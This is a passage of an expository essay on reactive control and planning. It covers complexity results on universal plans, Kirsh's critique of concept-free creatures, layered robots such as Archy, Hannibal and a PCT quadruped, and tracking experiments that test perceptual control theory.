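Blockhead was a small relative of Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and Chapman built in 1987 to play a video game about a penguin that dodges bees among blocks of ice. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, the host of Oddly Influenced describes Pengi as no less ignorant of the "big picture" of its surroundings than a diving gannet. Pengi is reactive in the wider sense used here, though Chapman insisted that it was not, because its visual system stored state.

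Chapman wrote that many tasks require plans, and that Pengi's design was good at getting around in the world but not at solving problems. Pengi worked only in its own game, didn't improve with practice, and couldn't recognize some kinds of novelty.

### When no compact rule exists

Ginsberg and Chapman disagreed mainly about whether the tasks that matter have enough structure. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, have since identified some tasks that almost certainly don't.

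Bart Selman proved in 1994 that for some goals in the world of stacked blocks, no small and fast universal plan can always find the shortest solution, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. Here, "small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Blockhead doesn't contradict this result because it doesn't look for the shortest solution, and may pick an "e" from under a pile of junk when another "e" is free.

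Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), found tasks that no small, fast universal plan can reliably solve. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a task for an agent. Suppose a festival organiser has to announce each of 50 bands for either Friday or Saturday and cannot change an announcement once it is made. The organiser needs the help of every volunteer. Each volunteer has three wishes, such as "band 7 on Friday, band 12 on Saturday, or band 30 on Friday", and will help if at least one comes true.

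A universal plan for this task would prescribe each announcement based on the volunteers' wishes and the announcements so far. Since no announcement can be changed, even the first one must leave a solution possible. If a small, fast plan always succeeded, following it would solve every such puzzle quickly. That would imply a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe differ in difficulty.

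The proof applies whether the plan comes from a designer, evolution or training, even with unlimited time to prepare it. But the result concerns how size and time grow in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a compact plan for 50 bands in particular, or one that handles most festivals an organiser is likely to meet.

The theorem also applies to planners, but they can give up speed. Jonsson and Bäckström show that without the time limit, a small universal plan is easy to construct. At every step, it runs a planner from scratch, takes the first action of the shortest solution and discards the rest. Without the size limit, the agent can quickly look up its action in a huge table.

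The planner in this construction has to find the *shortest* solution. Suppose the goal is to open a door, and the agent can also switch a light on or off. A planner that accepts longer solutions might propose flicking the switch and then opening the door, whether the light is on or off. An agent that takes only the first action and then plans again will flick the switch forever, while one that remembered its plan would open the door on the second step.

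If the organiser could move bands freely, it would be enough to step through the arrangements in order, like the digits of an odometer, until every volunteer was satisfied. The current programme would determine the next one, so the organiser would need no memory. But fifty bands have about 10^15 arrangements, and at one arrangement a second the search could take 36 million years. Like the bug rules, this simple rule replaces planning with trial and error, so it needs moves that can be undone and enough time to undo them.

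### A stack that solves the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search, although it looks at first like another task that requires it. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a pile of discs of different sizes on peg A. The player must move the pile to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs can form 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, many of which seem to undo earlier progress.

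Yet a stack of ten simple loops can solve it. Each loop senses which peg its disc is on and has a reference, which is the peg the disc should be on. The reference for the largest disc is peg C. If a disc is at its reference, its loop passes the same reference down to the next smaller disc. If not, the smaller disc has to get out of the way, so the loop passes down the third peg, the one the larger disc is neither on nor moving to. At each step, the stack moves the smallest disc that is not at its reference.

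The table follows three discs from start to finish. "A (C)" means that the disc is on peg A and its reference is C.

| Large disc | Medium disc | Small disc | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (C) | A (B) | A (C) | Small to C |
| A (C) | A (B) | C (C) | Medium to B |
| A (C) | B (B) | C (B) | Small to B |
| A (C) | B (B) | B (B) | Large to C |
| C (C) | B (C) | B (A) | Small to A |
| C (C) | B (C) | A (A) | Medium to C |
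| C (C) | C (C) | A (C) | Small to C |

The same loops work from any legal arrangement of the discs. If someone moves a disc to another legal position, the loops' references change accordingly and the loops continue from there. Together they form a universal plan that covers all 59,049 arrangements with only ten checks per move. They store nothing between moves, and none of them predicts what a move will lead to.

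The planning, if it counts as planning, happened when someone noticed that a large disc can move only when all the smaller ones are on the third peg. This holds for every disc and any number of discs, so a designer can build it into each loop once. Whether that makes the finished stack of loops rational, or only its designer, is an old dispute that also arises with thermostats. Nobody knows of a similar regularity that would always solve the festival problem, and Jonsson and Bäckström's result is strong evidence that none exists.

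### What a creature without concepts would lack

Kirsh's objection concerns a different kind of structure, which people use to recognize, compare and talk about things. He was criticizing Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built layered machines without planners. Kirsh understood Brooks to claim that perhaps 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts.

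In Kirsh's account of this position, a designer should build a creature one activity at a time, such as wandering, avoiding obstacles or collecting cans. Each activity needs only a few cues from the world, and the creature can look again instead of storing a description. The hard part is deciding which activity should take control at each moment. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, added that computer design had misled researchers about how thought works, and that intelligence in living things works completely differently.

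Kirsh agreed that this approach could go surprisingly far. He used *concept* to mean the ability to pick out something that different things or situations share and to combine it freely with other concepts. Someone with the concept "red" can recognize red apples and red paint, and can also imagine how a door would look if it were red.

Kirsh's example from perception is a creature that has taken a wrong turn and needs to go back. A landmark looks different from behind, so the creature has to recognize it from a new angle. Many animals solve this problem by scent, and Lumelsky and Stepanov's robot uses coordinates. Kirsh also asked how a creature could grasp objects of unfamiliar shape and weight without working out where their centre of mass is. He thought a table of shapes and grips would be enormous. This is the same argument as Ginsberg's and has the same weakness, since grips may have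 enough structure for a compact rule to replace the table. Kirsh himself said that the representations needed for grasping were not concepts.

His example about learning was a robot that recognizes drink cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle. These cues don't help it recognize a coffee cup, although picking up a cup is much the same task. To apply what it has learned to cups, the robot would need to represent what cans and cups have in common. This is a serious objection to machines whose designers choose each cue by hand. It leaves open whether a training process could find more general cues.

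Kirsh's examples of control concern conflicting desires and unexpected failures. A simple creature might choose whichever available food it most wants, as some people do in front of an open refrigerator. Kirsh, however, would skip a dull breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch he can't yet see or smell. A stack can combine many errors at once, as Kennaway's robot did, and could learn that vouchers usually lead to good lunches, but it would have more trouble with an offer unlike any it had met before. When the standard fixes fail, a radio repairer can reason about how the set works, while a creature that has run out of responses can only give up or try something at random.

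The hardest case for a plain stack is advice. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see the friend on crutches, and may recognize a distant figure on crutches as the friend. One sentence has changed how they will respond in a situation that hasn't occurred yet. A stack could have a special input for such a message only if its designer had foreseen it. To use arbitrary messages, it would need parts that combine as the words do, and those parts would be concepts in Kirsh's sense.

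An agent can use concepts without planning. Kirsh mentions recalling similar cases and taking advice as kinds of thinking that use concepts without a detailed model of the world. Powers's hierarchy, which has a level for categories, could follow the instruction "bring a cup" without comparing ways to do it. Some of Kirsh's other cases do involve planning, such as working out how a rival would interpret different moves. He doesn't prove that a reactive system must fail in these cases, but he finds it "hard to see" how one could succeed without representing the alternatives.

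### What memory and learning can add

Some reactive systems fail only because they have no memory. Suppose a robot must turn left at one junction and right at the next, and the two look exactly alike. No rule that depends only on the current view can make the robot take both turns correctly, but one bit of memory is enough. The robot in the U-shaped wall has the same problem on a larger scale, and so do Kirsh's creatures that need to retrace their steps.

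Learning could remove other limits, such as Pengi's inability to recognize some kinds of novelty. Powers's reorganization might extend a stack through learning, but only if the creature survives its mistakes and meets similar problems again. It cannot help with a ledge if the first fall is fatal.

Neither memory nor learning can supply information that hasn't reached the system, so the lower bound on the robot's path holds for every stack. The limit on small, fast rules also applies to stacks that have a modest memory or have finished training, since they are still small and fast when the festival begins.

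A planner can do better than such a stack if it has time to think before an irreversible choice. With an hour before the first announcement, it can test arrangements of the bands without committing to any. A reactive stack would make the same first announcement after an hour as after a second. It would be planning if it spent the hour trying out arrangements internally, as Powers's imagination connection might allow.

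## Robots built by hand from layered loops

A plain stack of control loops is better suited to walking than to scheduling a festival. The next step can usually correct a bad one, and a robot that has begun to topple has no time to compare plans. Since the 1980s, researchers have built walking, reaching and game-playing machines from layers of simple controllers, choosing by hand what each controller senses. Some followed Powers's theory, and others followed Rodney Brooks, whose layers interact differently.

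### Archy

Kennaway's simulated six-legged robot, Archy, has a shoulder on each leg that swings up and down and from front to back, and an elbow that opens and closes. The 18 joint-speed loops at the bottom of the hierarchy apply torque, or turning force. On their own, with references of zero, they let Archy sink slowly to the ground, because they slow the fall but none of them senses how far the body has dropped.

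The six loops above them sense the body only in relation to the feet and the ground. The height loop senses the distance from the body's centre to the ground directly below it. The forward and sideways loops compare the body's position with the average position of the feet. The heading loop uses the shoulder angles. If all six legs point further to the right than usual, the body is facing left of its feet. The last two loops sense pitch and roll, the body's tilt from front to back and from side to side.

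A fixed script, rather than a loop, controls where the feet go. It lifts the front pair, swings them forward and puts them down, then does the same with the middle pair and the rear pair. Suppose each step carries a foot 6 cm forward. Once the front pair has stepped, the average position of the six feet is 2 cm further forward, so the forward loop measures the body as 2 cm too far back. It swings all the legs backwards, which pushes the body forward until it has caught up. After all three pairs have stepped, the body has moved 6 cm. Turning works the same way. The script swings the feet round to the right, and the heading loop turns the body after them.

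Two more controllers steer Archy towards a landmark. One classifies the landmark's direction as ahead, left, right or out of sight, and the other classifies its distance as near or far. Archy turns left if the landmark is on the left, and right if it is on the right or out of sight. If the landmark is ahead, Archy walks when it is far away and stops when it is near. These rules form a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, with eight entries. This is the only place where Archy departs from the stack pattern, because these controllers select a script of movements instead of setting a reference.

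When Kennaway applied random or rhythmic forces to the body, it barely appeared to move, because the legs pushed back just hard enough to keep it still. If he switched off the height loop while a force was pressing down, Archy dropped to the ground at once, and it stood up again when he switched the loop back on. With some legs disabled, Archy still held its body in position as long as enough legs remained for balance, though less well than with all six. Versions with four, eight and ten legs also worked.

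In another test, the landmark stood on the far side of a short staircase that led up and then down. Archy walked over the stairs without any information that they were there. It only had to lift its feet high enough to clear each step.

The later version with 44 proportional controllers walked over hills in search of food, against a simulated wind and the occasional shove. Onlookers thought it had planned its way round a hill and chosen one piece of food over another, but it had no information about how many pieces there were or where they lay. People apparently find it hard to tell a chosen path from one that results from the slope and a few corrections, so a robot's path over open ground is poor evidence of planning. A U-shaped wall in front of the food would be a better test, because a planner with a map would go round it, while a robot following rules like Archy's would walk straight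 in.

The simulation made walking easier than it is by moving each foot instantly and ignoring the mass of the legs. Kennaway wrote that only a physical robot could show for certain that the approach worked, though he was encouraged by how much disturbance Archy tolerated. In *A Simple and Robust Hierarchical Control System for a Walking Robot* (2004), he applied Powers's architecture to several problems in robotics and suggested that it might be widely useful.

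### A four-legged robot on loose rocks

Two neuroscientists at Duke University, Barter and Yin, later built a physical robot on the same principles. *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (2021) describes the robot, which has four legs with three joints each and four levels of control.

| Level | What its loops sense | Number of loops | What they set |
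|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Direction and distance of a target | 2 | References for the trunk's heading and forward position |
| 3 | Position and orientation of the trunk; position of each foot | 6 for the trunk, 12 for the feet | References for joint speed |
| 2 | Speed of each joint | 12 | References for torque |
| 1 | Torque at each joint | 12 | Motor commands |

That makes 44 loops. The two lowest levels together make the legs yield slowly when pushed, as if moving through thick oil. A push turns the joint, and the speed loop detects an error and signals the torque loop to increase resistance. A faster push meets more resistance.

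The trunk loops and the foot loops both need the legs, so they could easily conflict. Barter and Yin avoid this by letting the trunk loops control a leg only while it is on the ground and the foot loops only while it is in the air. A small rhythm generator for each leg makes the switch and changes the reference for the foot's height, so that the foot rises and comes down again. When the foot touches the ground, control returns to the trunk loops. The legs step in diagonal pairs.

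In one test, the experimenters hung the robot by its trunk and tipped it at random, and its feet stayed almost still in space. In another, they tilted a platform the robot was standing on, and its trunk stayed close to level. The robot also recovered its posture when they pushed it from the side. They then switched off the pitch loop while the robot was stepping on the spot. The trunk gradually tilted because each step disturbed it slightly and nothing corrected the error. It straightened when they switched the loop back on.

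Finally, they had the robot walk to sequences of targets over rocks. They ran 19 sessions with 46 targets on piled rocks and 18 sessions with 54 targets on loose ones, and they report that it reached targets reliably. It had no training and no advance information about the terrain.

The robot walks at about 8 cm per second and lifts its feet only about 2 cm. Barter and Yin blame the cheap motors in a machine that cost less than 3,000 dollars in total. They may be right, but slow walking is also an easier test of feedback. If a correction arrives a tenth of a second late, this robot has moved less than a centimetre, while a robot running at 2 metres per second would have moved 20 centimetres.

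Barter and Yin write that their design needs neither inverse nor forward kinematics. *Inverse kinematics* means calculating which joint angles would put a foot in a desired place, and the robot never does this. If a foot is too low, its loop sends the three joints speeds that raise it until the error is gone. *Forward kinematics* means calculating where the foot is from the present joint angles. The claim that the design doesn't need this is hard to accept, because the third level does this calculation, using trigonometry and the known lengths of the leg segments. Similarly, Kennaway wrote in 1999 that Archy had no model of itself, but ten years later he granted that it had a model of its own geometry.

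The third level also has some geometry built into it. If a leg has two 10 cm segments and the foot is directly below the hip, opening the knee from 90 to 100 degrees raises the hip by 1.2 cm, but going from 160 to 170 degrees raises it by only 0.2 cm. A loop with a fixed gain would therefore respond about five times as strongly when the robot is crouching as when its legs are nearly straight. Barter and Yin added a rule that adjusts the gain to the posture. The designers thus built a fair amount of information about the robot's body into the stack, though it needs no model of the rocks.

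The robot also has no sensors to detect its surroundings. It estimates its position by adding up its own movements, and the experimenters enter the target's location. If its feet slip by 10 cm, the estimate is wrong by about as much, and no loop can detect the error, just as the thermostat with the candle beside it can't detect that its reading is wrong for the room.

Barter and Yin argue that planners with detailed models, and systems trained by trial and error, do badly in unpredictable surroundings. But they didn't test a rival controller on the same body, and robots with trained controllers had already crossed difficult ground by 2020.

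### An arm and two video games

Reaching for an object is another task for which engineers often calculate a path in advance. Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, built an arm with four joints that senses its joint angles, the pressure at one point of contact, and the position of its hand through a camera. Nobody programmed a path into it, but its movements shared several features with human ones. For instance, long and short reaches took about the same time, though even a simple loop does this, because its time constant doesn't depend on the distance.

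Matić and colleagues then blocked the wrist, tilted the writing surface, fitted a tool to the hand and rotated the camera. The arm adapted to each change without reprogramming. The loops kept moving the joints until the camera showed the hand in the right place, whereas a stored list of joint angles would have missed the target once the tool made the hand longer. The arm was slow and imprecise, which Matić and colleagues attributed to its home-made parts.

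Video games allow a more direct comparison because many systems have played the same ones. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, tested a stack of four loops on Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

The top loop perceives the distance between paddle and ball, with a reference of zero. Its error sets the reference for the paddle's direction, left or right. The error in direction sets the reference for the paddle's position, and the error in position sets the reference for pressing the buttons. Gulrez and Mansell set all four gains to 1 and used the same stack for both games.

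The stack played the games for 500 episodes without any training. Its best score in Breakout was 862, two points short of the listed human record, and its best result in Pong was an 18-point win, where the maximum is 21. The learning systems in the comparison had trained on between 4 million and 200 million frames, and the best of them scored just over 600 in Breakout.

The averages are less striking. The stack scored a little over 400 in Breakout and won at Pong by 5 or 6 points. The Breakout score listed for DQN, an influential trained system from 2015, is 401, which its developers reported as an average, so the two systems performed about equally well. In Pong, all but one of the listed trained systems scored 21. The stack also won every Pong game by 21 points when it could act on every frame, so Gulrez and Mansell collected their data in a harder mode that skips frames.

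Following the ball works only while the paddle can keep up. Suppose the ball starts directly above the paddle and takes 40 frames to come down. It moves sideways at 3 pixels per frame, bounces off a wall 60 pixels away and returns to where it started. A player who predicted the bounce could leave the paddle where it was. A paddle that follows the ball at 2 pixels per frame chases it towards the wall, meets it on the way back, then falls behind again and ends up 16 pixels from where the ball lands. A fixed rule that aimed at the predicted landing point would still be enough, without comparing courses of action.

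The stack had trouble near the end of Breakout, when one or two bricks remained and the game got stuck in a repeating pattern. The stack usually lost a life after that. A human player might hit the ball off-centre to change its angle, but no loop in the stack perceives the bricks.

Gulrez and Mansell also mention an earlier robot that balanced an inverted pendulum, a task like keeping a broom upright on one's hand. According to them, a PCT controller did better than a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design whose gains an engineer calculates from a model of the machine. This is a rare comparison with another kind of controller, but the regulator is also a fixed feedback rule and doesn't plan while it runs.

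### Brooks's robots

Brooks proposed the *subsumption architecture* in 1986. Ferrell describes it in *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*. Each layer is a network of very small programs that send one another messages, and each program has a few internal states and a timer. The lowest layer gives the robot a basic skill, such as standing, and the designer tests it before adding another layer on top. The lower layers keep running and have no information about the higher ones. A higher layer takes control by blocking messages into or out of a lower program.

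In PCT, a higher loop works by setting references for the lower ones. Suppose a robot walking north comes to a boulder. In a typical subsumption design, the obstacle-avoidance layer blocks the walking layer's commands and drives the legs itself until the way is clear. In a PCT stack, the obstacle-avoidance loop changes the heading reference to north-east, and the walking loops carry on as before. The same obstacle-avoidance loop would work on a robot with wheels. Kennaway points out that subsumption doesn't prescribe how designers should connect the controllers, so the contrast isn't absolute.

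Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, had wheels and a ring of sonar sensors. Its lowest layer moved it away from anything nearby, the second made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. The wandering layer chose a new direction about every ten seconds. Allen combined this direction with the push away from obstacles, so this part of the robot worked much like two upper loops sharing a lower one.

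Genghis, a six-legged robot from the late 1980s, weighed about a kilogram and ran on 57 of the small programs. One of them added up how far forward all six legs were and nudged every leg until the total was zero. So when one leg lifted and swung forward, the others moved back a little and pushed the body forward. Archy's forward loop later did the same job. Genghis could clamber over rough ground and used heat sensors to follow people.

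Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's offices without a central program to keep track of the task. One behaviour drove the robot towards anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. The arm reached out whenever the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Each behaviour put the robot in a situation that triggered the next. If a person put a can straight into the hand, Herbert still gripped it and took it home.

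Hannibal was much more complex, with 19 movable joints, over 100 sensors and 8 computers in a 6-pound body about the size of a bread box. Ferrell divided its control among about 1,500 small programs in three levels, one for sensing and moving, one for walking on flat ground and one for rough ground. She reports that Hannibal walked over a variety of terrain and kept going through many hardware failures. For example, it combined several different sensors to detect that a foot was on the ground, so one broken sensor didn't cause an error. She also treated each leg as a separate robot that had to coordinate with the others, which kept the individual controllers fairly simple.

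### Why it became hard to add layers

Designers must decide which programs may block messages from which others. Hannibal has ten main behaviours for rough ground, including one for stepping over gaps and one for avoiding cliffs. When there is no ground beneath a foot, the gap behaviour would make the robot reach further forward, while the cliff behaviour would make it back away. Ferrell warns that designers must keep conflicting behaviours from being active at the same time. When several programs request the same motor, Hannibal grants only one request, according to priorities that Ferrell fixed in advance.

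Ten behaviours make 45 pairs that might conflict, and twenty make 190. Many of these pairs never conflict in practice, but the designer has to find out which ones do. In a stack, several upper loops can add their outputs to the same reference, so one loop doesn't always have to override the others when they conflict. The designer still has to choose connections and gains that keep the loops from working against each other, as Barter and Yin did when they shared out the legs.

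Another difficulty with subsumption is that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force the designer to rework everything above it. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described this problem in 1991. A PCT loop should be less fragile in this respect because it connects to the level below only through references and perceptions, but nobody has built a PCT robot anywhere near as large as Hannibal to test this.

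Hannibal shows that subsumption could grow a great deal as long as the task stayed the same. It had far more programs than Genghis and coped with harder ground and broken parts, but it was still a walking robot. A different kind of task was more of a problem. Herbert's behaviours, for example, had no way to represent an instruction to fetch the can from the second office on the left, or to leave a half-full can alone until the evening. This limitation is close to Kirsh's complaint about creatures without concepts.

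### A planner on top

By the early 1990s, several groups had settled on a similar remedy, the *three-layer architecture*. Fast feedback loops form the bottom layer. The middle layer, often called the sequencer, switches behaviours on and off and reacts when one fails, such as when a door doesn't open. The top layer is a planner, which can take as long as it needs. Connell himself described such a robot in 1992, with subsumption in the middle and a layer using a rough map above it.

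Erann Gat, who developed one of these designs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, distinguished the layers by what they store. The bottom layer stores almost nothing, the middle layer stores a record of the past, and only the top layer stores predictions about the future.

The planner goes on top because it is slow. Earlier robots, such as Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, had to finish planning before they could move. If a planner needs 5 seconds and the robot travels at half a metre per second, the robot covers 2.5 metres before the planner can respond to someone who steps into its path. A loop that acts ten times a second responds within 5 centimetres of travel. Without a planner, though, the loops would be permanently stuck behind the U-shaped wall. A planner with a map could send them to a point near the tip of one arm, then to a point beyond the back wall, and then to the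 charger, and the loops could reach all three.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates layered control with a delivery robot. The bottom layer steers the robot and reports its position, its direction and whether its single whisker is touching something. The middle layer receives a target's coordinates and steers towards them, but turns left whenever the whisker touches an obstacle. The top layer has a list of named places to visit. It looks up the coordinates of the first, passes them down, and goes on to the next when the middle layer reports that the robot has arrived or run out of time.

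All three layers are reactive, even though the textbook calls the top one "follow plan". The top layer stores a list and works through it, as a loop at Powers's sequence level would, and its targets act as references for the layer below. The planning happens when the list is made. Suppose the robot has to visit five places and must collect a parcel from the storeroom before delivering it to one of the offices. Of the 120 possible orders, 60 put the storeroom before that office. A program that compares the lengths of those 60 routes and picks one is a planner in the sense used here, and so is a person who does the same and writes the list by hand.

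The four levels of control loops determined how the robot placed its feet, but Barter and Yin chose its targets among the rocks and their order. A planning program above those levels could make these choices instead, without any change to the loops. The whole machine would then be a deliberative agent, though the loops controlling its body would still do no reasoning.

### What the designers chose to sense

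An earlier version of Archy could not climb stairs. Its pitch and roll loops sensed the body's tilt relative to gravity, so they kept the body level. On stairs that rise at 30 degrees, a level body 30 cm long needs its rear legs to reach about 17 cm lower than its front legs, and Archy's legs weren't suited to that. Kennaway fixed this by making the two loops sense tilt relative to the plane through the feet, so that the body tilted with the staircase.

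Nothing in the earlier stack could have found this solution. Its pitch loop kept the body level, as designed, and produced no error to show that it was controlling the wrong perception. Powers's reorganization might eventually have made the change if a failed climb had led to a lasting intrinsic error, but Archy had neither reorganization nor anything like hunger. Kennaway found the solution because he knew what the robot was for, saw that it was failing and worked out why.

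The Atari stack depended even more on such choices. After Gulrez and Mansell cropped each frame and reduced it to black and white, it contained 13,200 pixels. Ordinary image-processing software then found the ball and the paddle, and the top loop received a single number, the distance between them. With that number and a reference of zero, a player has little of the game left to solve. Ginsberg had objected to Nilsson's block-stacking sensors on the same grounds. DQN had to learn for itself how to get from pixels to controls, and its developers used the same design for dozens of games, many without a ball or a paddle.

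Gulrez and Mansell reply that designers can derive the right perceptions from a systematic analysis of the sensors, the controls and the task. That seems fair for a paddle game, where the player has to bring the paddle under the ball, so the distance between them is an obvious thing to control. It is much less obvious what a robot should perceive to fetch a half-full can in the evening, or to notice that a colleague needs help.

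Barter and Yin's robot crossed the rocks without a plan for its footsteps, which shows that a stack can do so, regardless of who decided what its loops should sense. But a finished robot gives little indication of how hard it would be to build a stack for the next task. A fair estimate would need a record of the perceptions that designers tried and dropped. Kennaway's paper mentions one such perception, and the robot could not climb stairs until he replaced it.

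## Experiments on people and animals

Kennaway and the other designers knew what their robots' control loops sensed because they had written the programs. Experimenters have no such program for a person or an animal, so they must infer from behavior which perceptions, if any, the subject is controlling. Most of the PCT evidence comes from a task that resembles a very simple video game.

### The tracking task

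In a *tracking task*, a person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target on a computer screen. In many versions, the computer also pushes the cursor around with a slowly changing disturbance, so that

cursor = handle + disturbance

The disturbance doesn't appear on the screen. The person sees where the cursor is but can't tell how much of its position is due to the handle.

Suppose the target stays at 0, the disturbance swings between −50 and 50 every five seconds, and the person acts as a loop that moves the handle at 8.64 units per second for every unit of error. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) fitted this value to one participant. Under these conditions, the cursor strays at most 7 units from the target. The handle almost exactly mirrors the disturbance (correlation −0.99), but its correlation with the cursor is zero.

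The zero correlation looks odd because the cursor is the only thing guiding the hand. It occurs because the handle's position depends on the running total of past errors. The handle is furthest from the centre when the error passes through zero, and it moves fastest when the error is largest. A researcher who compared what this person saw with where the hand was at each moment would find no relationship, so PCT researchers distrust experiments that look for the causes of behaviour by correlating stimuli with responses.

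### The test for the controlled variable

PCT researchers use the *test for the controlled variable* to find out whether a person is controlling a quantity. The researcher first works out how much a gentle disturbance would change the quantity if the person did nothing, then applies the disturbance. If the quantity hardly changes, the researcher checks that the person's own actions are cancelling the disturbance and that the person can perceive the quantity. A quantity that passes these checks is the best guess at what the person is controlling until the researcher finds a better one.

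Powers measured the strength of control with a *stability factor*:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The expected variance is the variance the cursor would have if the handle and the disturbance moved independently. S is zero when there is no control and becomes more negative as control improves. In the example above, S is −8.8. Parker (2018), in the thesis *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, found values between −4 and −12 in the studies that reported S.

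The test also works on animals. A rat dodges when another rat tries to steal the food it is eating, and its dodges vary a great deal. Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis suggested in 2011 that the rat is controlling its distance from the thief. As Parker describes their results, the dodges correlated with the thief's movements, but the distance did not. This is the same pattern as in the tracking task, with the thief as the disturbance.

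Sometimes two quantities pass the test equally well. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a target beside it might be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line joining them. An angle of one degree corresponds to a vertical error of 0.9 mm when the cursor and target are 5 cm apart, and 3.5 mm when they are 20 cm apart. A person who controls the angle should therefore make larger vertical errors when the gap is wider, while a person who controls the distance should not. Marken used this difference in 2014 to compare the two possibilities.

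### Three models of one person

Bourbon and Powers used a tracking task to compare three accounts of behaviour. Their participant first practised with a target that moved up and down at a constant speed. The target then changed speed at random, and in the last phase a hidden disturbance also acted on the cursor. The participant had not practised under either new condition.

The stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target's position. The planned-output model repeated the target movement from the practice phase, and it stood for theories in which the brain works out its movements in advance. The control model used a single loop that perceived the distance between cursor and target. Bourbon and Powers set each model's parameters from the practice phase and never changed them. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the participant's.

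| | Constant speed | Changing speed | Changing speed and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.296 |
| Planned output | 0.977 | 0.230 | 0.119 |
| Control | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who keeps the cursor near the target has to move the handle by roughly the target's position minus the disturbance. Any two systems that do the task well will therefore move the handle in very similar ways, even if they work differently inside.

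The cursor is a harder test because its distance from the target reflects the participant's mistakes. In the last phase, the participant's cursor had a correlation of 0.940 with the target, so a model that tracked the target perfectly would also have had a correlation of 0.940 with the participant's cursor. The control model's correlation was 0.969, which leaves about half as much variation unexplained. The model therefore reproduced some of the participant's errors.

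The planned-output model was a weak comparison because it took no input from the screen once the run had started, and few psychologists believe that people track targets that way. Bourbon and Powers anticipated this objection, arguing that a planner that compared its plan with its perceptions and corrected the difference would be a control system. That is true, but it would still be a planner. As Parker points out, most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, and the experiment didn't test any of them.

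In an experiment published in 1989, Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle on the cursor partway through a run, without any visible sign. The participant and the control model both began to push the cursor further from the target, and each attempt to correct the error increased it. In a loop with the gain above, an error grows about 32-fold in 0.4 seconds. The participant recovered after roughly that long, but the model did not.

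Powers and colleagues had foreseen this weakness in 1960, when they wrote that a bare stack would be helpless if an action began to have the opposite effect. Marken and Powers repaired the model by adding a second loop, which detected the runaway error and reversed the direction of the first loop's output. The new model matched the participant again. Its upper loop changes how the lower one works instead of setting its reference, so the repair supports a second level of control, but not quite the kind found in a stack.

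### The record of the tracking studies

Maximilian Parker and his co-authors reviewed this work in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking studies* (2020). Among 193 articles, they found 13 studies, with 53 participants in total, that compared a PCT model with people's tracking. The review found good evidence that people act against disturbances to keep perceptions at their own reference values. None of the studies modelled reorganization, the process PCT uses to explain learning.

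Parker's thesis contains an earlier version of the review with more detail about the methods. The reported correlations between models and people ranged from 0.961 to 0.999. But most studies measured the fit on the same runs used to set the model's parameters, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. In several of them, the only participant was an author of the study.

In a more careful experiment in 2017, Parker and colleagues had 20 adults each complete 45 one-minute tracking runs, two thirds of them in one session and the rest a week later. They fitted a model to each person's first 15 runs and tested it on the others. A person's own model predicted their tracking better than models fitted to other people did, so it had captured something stable about how that person tracked.

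The studies left a larger gap in the evidence about prediction. When a target moves unpredictably, people trail it by roughly 180 to 450 milliseconds. When it moves in a regular wave, they soon learn to follow it with almost no lag. A simple loop that receives its perception late can't do this, because it corrects an error only after the error has occurred.

*Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people see a moving target as further along its path than their delayed signals would place it, by an amount that depends on its speed. Suppose the signals arrive 180 milliseconds late and the target moves in a wave that repeats every two seconds. Adding 180 milliseconds' worth of movement to the delayed position reduces the lag to about 16 milliseconds, but also exaggerates the wave's size by 15 per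 cent. The control loop can do this without storing the wave's pattern, although extrapolating a movement is already a small act of prediction.

When a regularly moving target briefly disappears, people can keep following its pattern, though their timing errors grow. They have no visible speed to extrapolate from, so they must be using something they have stored. Powers's imagination connection might supply it, but none of the tracking studies tested that idea.

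### Looking for the levels

Most tracking experiments need only one control loop, so they reveal little about hierarchy. Marken designed several that need more than one. In *Perceptual organization of behavior* (1986), people moved two handles at once to keep the distances between two pairs of lines constant. They succeeded even though separate unseen disturbances acted on the lines, and they succeeded again after Marken changed how the handles were connected to the lines.

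In another version, moving one handle also disturbed the distance that the other handle was controlling. The two hands then began to move in a coordinated way, as if the nervous system tied them together. Marken explained this as each hand correcting the disturbances the other caused. His model had two loops for the positions of the lines and two above them that set their references. Its correlation with people's behaviour was typically about 0.99.

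Other researchers found a similar effect in 2001 with the two flags that Wilson and Marken later argued about. *The PCT Model of Bimanual Coordination* reports that the left flag turned as fast as its handle, but the right flag turned only three quarters as fast. To keep the flags symmetrical, people had to turn the right handle four times for every three turns of the left. They could do it, which suggests that they organized their movements around what they saw the flags do.

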